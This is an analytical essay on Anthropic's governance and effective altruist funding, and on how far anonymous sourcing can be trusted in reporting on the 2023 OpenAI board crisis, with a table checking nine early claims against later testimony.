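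Critics worried from the beginning about a limit on the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company's lawyers described the provision as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. The flotation changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can now do so if the employees side with them. He expects the trustees to run the company only once enough of the founders have left.

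### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's distance from the movement

In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor and Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that suited it. He and other critics have also said that effective altruist money connects the company, the campaigners for AI rules and officials who worked on AI under Joe Biden. In their view, the same few donors paid for the research institutes, the policy fellowships, some of the journalism and the lab itself.

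The records support much of the claim that effective altruist donors influenced frontier labs. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted to influence OpenAI, and its staff sat on the boards of two frontier labs. People close to the movement provided most of Anthropic's money in its first two years, and all of its first trustees came from the same group. A donor who supports a company before it has a product can affect whom it hires and what its purpose is, and later investors have to accept much of what is already in place. Anthropic also spends directly on politics, and this year it has given Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, $40 million, twice the amount it announced in February.

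A shared outlook is not enough to support Sacks's conclusion, which requires evidence that the donors directed the companies. The donors disagreed among themselves, and the companies often acted against their wishes. Tallinn wanted a pause, but Anthropic kept going and in 2026 dropped its own promise to pause, with Karnofsky's public support. OpenAI took Open Philanthropy's money to work on safety, then became the fast commercial company that many effective altruists blame for the race. In November 2023, before OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, Tallinn said the crisis showed how fragile governance schemes of this kind were.

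The accusation about regulation also has a weakness. Amodei replied to Sacks that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so it could hardly have been a way to crush start-ups. A critic could reply that large rivals matter more to Anthropic, but they can also more easily afford compliance.

Anthropic's leaders have gone further and denied that the label applies to them. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. That may be how she sees herself, but it is misleading about her distance from the movement, because she is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Her holding, as disclosed in the company's prospectus, includes his options and stock units.

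Dario Amodei was an adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, but his interest seems to go back further. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, Jared Kaplan recalled that he and Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good. Their topic was close to a definition of effective altruism, though the movement did not yet have a name.

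Anthropic's leaders could have avoided the effective altruist label for innocent reasons. Bankman-Fried had damaged it, the White House was hostile to it, and many people who give to malaria charities don't want to belong to a movement. But Anthropic would have been more believable if its leaders had said that they came out of this movement, still share some of its ideas and don't take orders from its donors, all of which fits the records.

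### The money starts to flow the other way

The question so far has been what donors could get from the labs, but Anthropic's founders and staff may soon be the larger donors, because the company's flotation in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic's employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. At the share price used for those estimates, the total is more than nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed.

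About half of the staff take part in the company's program to match pledged shares. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Much of the money will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants and have no deadline for paying the money out.

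Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University pointed out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that Anthropic therefore keeps control of the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

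The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the flotation price. In the filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the same promise about a third lower four weeks earlier, using the last private share price. The founders also each sold about 3.4 million shares in the flotation, a small part of their holdings, for some $280 million before costs.

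Donors can keep the votes attached to shares they give away. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, so he can vote them but can no longer profit from them. These shares are far too few to affect control of Anthropic, but if the founders made the same arrangement for everything they have pledged, they could become much poorer without losing any power over the company.

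Charities connected to effective altruism expect more funding. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expects more money from elsewhere. More donations could create a new problem for AI safety groups, because many of them criticise or test Anthropic's models and would find it awkward to depend on Anthropic's employees for their budgets. Open Philanthropy once worried about supplying too much of a grantee's income, and that concern is stronger when the donors work for the company the grantee is scrutinising.

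Nobody knows yet how much of the money will follow the movement's priorities. The founders haven't chosen the recipients of their pledge, and some of the early gifts have been conventional. Anthropic's first grants from a $50 million commitment to the San Francisco area went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy drive, among others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will also give to Trump Accounts, the government savings scheme for children.

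## How far anonymous sourcing and recency limit these accounts

Anonymous sourcing and recency limit some claims about these disputes much more than others. Share registers and grant pages can show what a donor paid and which votes came with the money, but not why four directors dismissed Altman or what he told his staff in private. Outsiders learned about motives and private conversations mostly from people who would not give their names, and most of the events are less than ten years old.

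### What newsrooms require of an unnamed source

The Associated Press allows anonymous material only if it is vital information (not opinion or speculation), the reporter can't get it any other way, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager has to approve it, and the agency routinely asks for more than one independent source. Reporters should describe the source as specifically as they can and, where relevant, give the source's motive for talking.

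Most reporting on the labs tells readers too little about its anonymous sources. The phrase "people familiar with the matter" gives neither a source's position nor a motive. When The Verge attributed a claim about the talks over Altman's return to a source close to him, readers could at least tell which side it came from.

The New York Times tightened its rules on anonymous sources in 2016. A department head or deputy had to approve most of them, and an editor had to know who the source was before publication, according to Poynter (2016). The paper had recently relied on an anonymous source for a false report that one of the San Bernardino attackers had posted openly about jihad. iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'* quotes Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's in-house critic, complaining that the Times already had a rule making anonymity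 "a last resort" and often failed to follow it.

The rule about editors wasn't new either. Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* reproduces an earlier memo in which the standards editor reminded staff of the rule and mentioned his occasional spot checks. Daniel Okrent, who held Sullivan's job in 2004, pointed out that nobody outside the paper can check whether editors obey it. Artspeak's *Daniel Okrent’s 2004 New York Times Column Even More Relevant Today* quotes a column in which he also cited a count where 40% of the articles sampled had at least one anonymous source.

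An editor who knows a source's name can rule out an invented source, but the source may still be wrong. To address this, the Times' 2004 policy, as Columbia Journalism Review describes it, was that the paper would ideally not grant anonymity to people without first-hand knowledge or for personal attacks, and would look for corroboration of damaging claims that are hard to verify. An engineer who had only heard about a letter to OpenAI's board would not meet the first-hand standard. The former xAI employee who called safety a "dead org" was giving an opinion, which the Associated Press wouldn't accept from an unnamed source.

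### Whether anonymous stories are accurate

Most surveys about anonymous sources measure whether readers trust them. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 82% of American adults thought journalists could sometimes use them, though most of that group said only in special cases. Another 18% thought it was never acceptable. These answers don't show whether anonymously sourced stories are accurate, since readers may distrust a story that is true.

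To measure accuracy, researchers need stories whose outcomes they can check later, such as newspaper reports that one company might buy another. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) traced 501 such rumours from 2000 to 2011 back to the first article, and in 92% of cases the original source was anonymous. It counted a rumour as accurate if the target received a public bid within a year, and 167 rumours, or one in three, met that test. Only 8.4% named the right bidder and came true within a month.

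The merger rumours were mostly forecasts, and about half the articles described only speculation. Most stories about the labs concern things that have already happened, so the study doesn't show that two-thirds of anonymous stories about OpenAI are false. It also can't show that named sources would have been more accurate, because nearly all the rumours had anonymous sources.

The definition of accuracy is also strict. Ahern and Sosyura acknowledge that a newspaper could correctly report advanced negotiations that then collapsed, but they would count that story as wrong. A report of OpenAI's talks with Anthropic in November 2023 would fail their test, although people on the call agree that it took place.

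The study's findings about the articles themselves are more useful. Rumours about large, famous companies were less likely to come true, perhaps because a newspaper will print a weaker story if many people want to read it. Articles were more accurate when they gave a specific price or the reporter specialised in the industry, and less accurate when they were full of words like "maybe" and "appears". Few companies are more newsworthy than OpenAI, so newspapers will probably print weaker stories about it than about, say, a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres.

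### The argument over reconstructed dialogue

Another problem is that scenes in recent histories need dialogue, which usually nobody recorded. Thucydides faced the same problem. He admitted that he could not remember speeches word for word, so he gave his speakers what he thought the occasion called for, while keeping to the general sense of what they had said.

The best-known modern case is Bob Woodward, whose books on American presidents describe private meetings in detail without naming most of his sources. He defends this by saying that the words and thoughts come from participants, colleagues with direct knowledge or documents. The essayist Joan Didion complained in 1996 that he passed on what insiders told him without thinking hard enough about it. A related worry is that only people who cooperate get to explain themselves, which rewards talking to the author more than telling the truth.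 Hao's sourcing rule for scenes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Sutskever's deposition provides a small test of this kind of reporting. OpenAI's lawyer read him two sentences from a Wall Street Journal article that Hagey had adapted from her book. One described him as waiting until the board's composition would allow Altman's removal, and he agreed. The other described him as astounded by the staff's reaction because he had expected them to cheer. He denied expecting cheers and said he had thought the staff wouldn't feel strongly either way.

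Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey for the article and didn't know who had. She correctly reported a plan that he had kept from most of his colleagues, but somebody else seems to have given her an exaggerated version of what he expected. Two sentences are too few to judge a book by, and Sutskever had some reason to deny an expectation that now sounds foolish. Still, an author's claims about a person's thoughts call for more caution than her claims about his actions, especially if he didn't talk to her.

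### Nine claims and what became of them

A week after The Verge's source contradicted Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two more people told The Messenger, a news site that has since closed, that the directors had received no letter about Q*. They also said it wasn't clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). Some of the early reporting can now be checked against later evidence, much of it from Musk's lawsuit.

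| Claim | Early report and its sourcing | Later record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter about Q* helped cause Altman's removal | Reuters, November 2023: two unnamed people, letter not seen | Unnamed people denied that the board had received it; WilmerHale ruled out safety and pace | Letter: open. Role in the removal: mostly contradicted |
| The directors acted because Altman was moving too fast for safety | Bloomberg and Kara Swisher, November 2023: unnamed people | Three directors testified that they mainly distrusted him | Contradicted as the main reason |
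| Murati's complaints helped the directors decide | The New York Times, March 2024: unnamed people | Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from her | Confirmed; what she wanted is open |
| Sutskever took complaints to the board | The New York Times, March 2024: unnamed people, denied by his lawyer | Toner testified that he had reached out | Confirmed |
| Directors discussed a merger with Anthropic | The Information, November 2023: unnamed source | Sutskever described the talks under oath | Confirmed; who began them is open |
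| Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had skipped a safety review | Hao, May 2025: unnamed sources | Toner gave a similar account under oath | Confirmed in outline; whether he knew is open |
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested equity | Vox, May 2024: documents | Altman admitted it and OpenAI dropped the terms | Confirmed |
| Amodei's group asked the board to remove Altman in 2020 | The New York Times, November 2023: three unnamed people | Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting; no director seems to have confirmed an approach | Open |
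| The Superalignment team never got its promised computing power | Fortune, May 2024: about six unnamed people | Leike complained of shortages; OpenAI published no figures | Open |

Unnamed sources were fairly accurate about whether events happened. They correctly reported that Murati criticised Altman to directors, that Sutskever approached the directors, and that the directors talked to Anthropic. They were less accurate about motives and about who had started a conversation. The two claims that later evidence mostly contradicts are both about why the directors acted, and the sources for those claims may not have known the directors' reasons at first hand.

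The safety motive is also the hardest claim to judge, because some of the directors' complaints about candour concerned safety reviews. Sutskever also testified at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and Reuters reported that he included the creation of safe AGI among those goals. A reader who takes "safety" to cover any worry about who will control AGI could reasonably call the claim partly confirmed. But the directors' testimony doesn't support the narrower version that spread in November 2023, in which Altman wanted to go faster and the board wanted to slow him down.

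These nine claims are not a random sample, so an accuracy rate calculated from them would be misleading. Most could be checked because a document existed or because Musk's lawyers wanted the answer. Claims backed by a document are more likely to be true, so the sample may make the reporting look more accurate than it is. Musk's lawyers were also looking for evidence against Altman, so a true story that reflected well on him was less likely to come up in court.

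No lawsuit has made Hassabis, Zuckerberg or Amodei answer questions under oath about the disputes inside their companies. The anonymous accounts of Google's negotiations with DeepMind have therefore faced far less scrutiny than those about OpenAI, though they may be just as reliable.

### What a second source is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading the report raises the odds that the claim is true from even to three to one, a probability of 75%. A second, independent report of the same quality triples the odds again to nine to one, or 90%.

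If both reporters heard the story from the same person, the second report adds no evidence, and the reader's confidence should stay at 75%. The chance that the story is false is then one in four, compared with one in ten if the reports were independent, though the two articles would look the same in either case. Repetition by other outlets doesn't change this. A reader who mistook ten copies of one report for ten independent reports would put the odds that the story is true at 59,049 to one, when they are still three to one.

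Readers usually don't know whether two authors share a source. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and that a true claim has a 60% chance of reaching each author and a false one has a 20% chance. With separate sources, both authors will have a true claim 36% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so a claim they both report is 90% likely to be true. With a shared source, the figures are 60% and 20%, and the claim is 75% likely to be true. If sharing is as likely as not, the averages are 48% and 12%, which makes the claim 80% likely to be true. That is slightly below the midpoint of 75% and 90% because two authors are more likely to have the same story when one person told it to both of them.

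This applies to the books by Hao and Hagey, which both describe Murati and Sutskever as important in starting the removal. Hao and Hagey talked to hundreds of people, but only about five (Murati, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) knew first-hand what Murati and Sutskever had told the directors. If each author had persuaded two of the five to talk, chosen at random, there would be a 70% chance that they shared at least one source. The actual chance may be higher, because the choice wouldn't be random: directors who had lost their seats had more reason to explain themselves.

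Agreement between the books is therefore some evidence, but much weaker evidence than the interview totals suggest. If Toner was a source for the books, her later court testimony repeats their account under oath, which makes it more reliable but not a new source. Sutskever's testimony adds more to Hagey's account because he had not talked to her for the article.

The reports about the Q* letter show how much it can matter whether anonymous sources are independent. In November 2023 the blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* noted that Reuters had two sources and The Verge only one. Adding The Messenger's two makes the count three to two against the letter having reached the board. Suppose the odds start even and each independent source multiplies or divides them by three. If Reuters' two sources were independent and the other three were all repeating one person, the chance that the letter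 reached the board would be 75%. If Reuters' two were repeating one person and the other three were independent, it would be 10%. The published reports don't give enough information to choose between these figures.

The numbers are only illustrative, because some sources deserve more weight than others. Someone close to the directors is better placed than a researcher to know what the directors received, but not what the researcher's colleagues wrote. Both groups of sources could be mostly right if researchers sent the letter to one person who never passed it on.

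### Errors that retelling adds

Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "key developments before the board's ouster" of Altman. Further down, the story described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. These descriptions don't quite match, and an early version of the headline used a stronger word than either, "precipitate", for the letter's role in the removal. Reuters later softened the headline, but the old wording survives in web addresses and on forums.

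Other outlets made stronger claims without new information. Capital Brief's *Letter about AI 'breakthrough' prompted ousting of Altman* presented the letter as the cause of the dismissal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q** said the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a model that threatened humanity. Nothing in the Reuters account supports this, and the IBTimes UK article itself included The Verge's denial. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) handled the story better by attributing the claim to Reuters, including the denial, and telling readers that nobody was sure the letter existed.

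Some accounts also get dates wrong. In April 2026 the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg compiled an article on Altman from several American outlets and wrote that tension had reached a critical point in early 2026, after OpenAI quietly dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI had closed that team in May 2024, the week its leaders resigned, and had said so publicly. The mistake makes an old grievance look like a new crisis and obscures the strength of OpenAI's reply, reported in the same article, that many of the New Yorker's stories were old and selectively chosen. The article also quotes an unnamed senior researcher about learning the full extent of Altman's actions only when they appeared in the news, but it doesn't identify the outlet that interviewed this person, so the quotation is nearly useless as evidence.

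Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for a year. He wrote his 52-page memo only after the directors asked for screenshots, and he couldn't remember when they had asked. Reuters reported in its headline that he had spent a year "gathering proof" of Altman's alleged dishonesty. Some readers will have taken this to mean that he spent a year compiling the memo, which his deposition doesn't support.

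The reporters were covering the trial, seven months after the deposition, so he may have told the jury something he had not told the lawyers. But they also report that he had thought about the removal for at least a year and prepared the memo at the board's request. They could easily have merged a year of thinking with a few weeks of collecting material. The difference matters for judging his motives, because spending a year building a file looks much more calculating than having doubts for a year and then answering a request. The trial transcript should settle the point, but until someone checks it, the deposition is the safer source.

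### Who gains from a story

Musk and OpenAI were opponents in court, and Sutskever, Murati and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Readers can easily see these interests, but not those of an unnamed source. Quartz's *What the financial media don't want you to know* describes the view that exclusive stories about mergers are almost always calculated leaks from late in a negotiation. The weekend after Altman's removal was also a negotiation, and a report that the board was about to give way could make that outcome more likely, because employees and investors would read it and act on it.

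Companies that plan to sell shares have reason to play down disputes, because they want investors to think that their managers get on well. Reuters mentioned OpenAI's potential trillion-dollar IPO in the same report as Sutskever's testimony about Altman's honesty. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so lawyers check it carefully. Anthropic's filing is therefore a better guide to who controls the company than its founders' interviews, although it covers only what the law requires or lawyers consider important.

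News organizations also have dealings with OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and it regularly mentions the suit in its coverage. OpenAI licenses work from other publishers, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Atlantic, News Corp (which owns The Wall Street Journal), Condé Nast (which owns The New Yorker and Wired) and Vox Media (which owned Vox and The Verge when it signed).

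There is little sign that these deals bought OpenAI kinder coverage. Vox published the exit papers in May 2024, the same month its owner announced its deal. The New Yorker printed the most damaging investigation of Altman so far, and Hagey works for a News Corp newspaper. But outsiders cannot count the stories that editors decided not to pursue. The Times's March 2024 report on Murati mostly embarrassed her, and it is hard to see how that helped the paper's copyright case. A lawsuit might still affect which stories a newspaper thinks are worth a reporter's time.

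Donors linked to effective altruism also pay for some of the journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has received money from Open Philanthropy. Vox's Future Perfect section, where Piper worked when she reported on the exit papers, accepted a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in 2022 for a project it later suspended. Mowshowitz, whose blog quotes long passages from paywalled articles, has helped recommend grants for a fund that relies heavily on Tallinn's money. Critics such as Sacks can fairly point out that these writers share some of the donors' assumptions about AI.

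Shared assumptions probably influence which company a writer investigates and how alarming an incident seems, but they matter less when the writer publishes a document. OpenAI accepted that the exit papers were real, and the dates on the text messages that Transformer published don't depend on who paid the reporter. A reader who distrusts an outlet's funders can still use its documents, while treating its unnamed sources and adjectives more cautiously.

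### What recency does to the record

Some of the evidence exists but isn't public. Sutskever's lawyers had designated his deposition highly confidential, and the copy that circulated in late 2025 contains only extracts, skipping from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. When Molo asked something that touched on protected material, lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft objected and he withdrew the question. Nobody seems to have published the second memo, about Brockman. If it resembles the one about Altman, it could change the account of who was fighting whom, because Hagey's version of the Anthropic split depends heavily on resentment of Brockman.

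California's unfinished suit over the Hugging Face break-in may produce other evidence. In the meantime, careful witnesses say the least when public interest is highest, because a company's lawyers will usually tell employees not to discuss a pending case.

Some records no longer exist. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email, and the dismissed researchers had set some of their Signal chats to delete automatically. Until 2023, Google let many staff chats disappear after a day, for which a federal judge criticised it that year, so the record of DeepMind's negotiations may have gaps too. British government departments must hand most of their surviving files to the National Archives after twenty years, but private companies have no such duty, and their records may never reach an archive.

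Even so, memory fades quickly. Two years after the removal, Sutskever could not remember which director had asked for the memo or how he had obtained texts between Altman and Brockman. He was also unsure when he had left OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer noted for the record that Musk's lawyers had highlighted passages in many of the exhibits they handed him, which may have guided what he did recall. He also missed much of what followed the decision, though he was one of the four people who made it. Reuters reported his testimony that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote.

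Hindsight is a separate problem from forgetting. Anthropic became very valuable, so the people who left OpenAI in 2020 now look far-sighted. If Anthropic had run out of money in 2022, the same resignations might look like a quarrel over status that got out of hand. The break-in at Hugging Face made some readers think the directors had been right to worry in 2023. Perhaps they were, but an event in 2026 can't show what Altman had told them three years earlier. Murati's 2022 list of complaints and Brockman's 2017 journal are more useful than most interviews because they were written before the outcome was known.

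One large advantage of recency is that nearly everyone involved is alive and can object to a mistake. Toner could correct Sutskever's account of the merger talks soon after it appeared, and Hao could fix her figures on water. A historian writing in fifty years may have more documents but won't be able to interview Murati about her motives.

### When naming a source would end a career

The Associated Press makes an exception to allow anonymity for whistleblowers who could lose their jobs, or in some countries their freedom or their lives, and cites Watergate and Abu Ghraib as stories that needed such sources. News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* quotes a Times editor on covering national security: "It's almost impossible to get people who know anything to talk."

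Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put its former employees in a similar position. Current staff who leak can still lose their jobs, and because only a handful of companies train frontier models, a researcher known for leaking may not find another job in the field.

Companies can also increase the need for anonymous sources by keeping reporters away from their staff. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) notes that OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years and later invited her to interview employees at its headquarters, but its communications team withdrew the invitation. OpenAI is entitled to refuse interviews, but doing so weakens any objection it makes that a critical account is one-sided.

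A rule against anonymous sources would have kept out true stories along with doubtful ones, because several of the confirmed claims in the table first reached the public through unnamed people. If newsrooms had insisted on named sources in November 2023, the public would still have had the board's notice, Lightcap's leaked memo and many posts by Altman's supporters. But the merger talks and the complaints from Murati and Sutskever might have stayed secret until witnesses described them under oath at least two years later. Those witnesses testified only because Musk had sued over a different matter.

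This defence works much better for an engineer than for an investor or an executive. The Associated Press complains that paid spokespeople ask for anonymity merely for convenience, and the source who told The Verge that the board had missed its deadline probably risked very little by talking. Readers can ask what a source would have risked by being named. Anonymity is easy to understand when a source could have lost their career, and it is little evidence either way about their honesty. But a source who risked only some embarrassment during a negotiation may well have talked to the press to influence the outcome.
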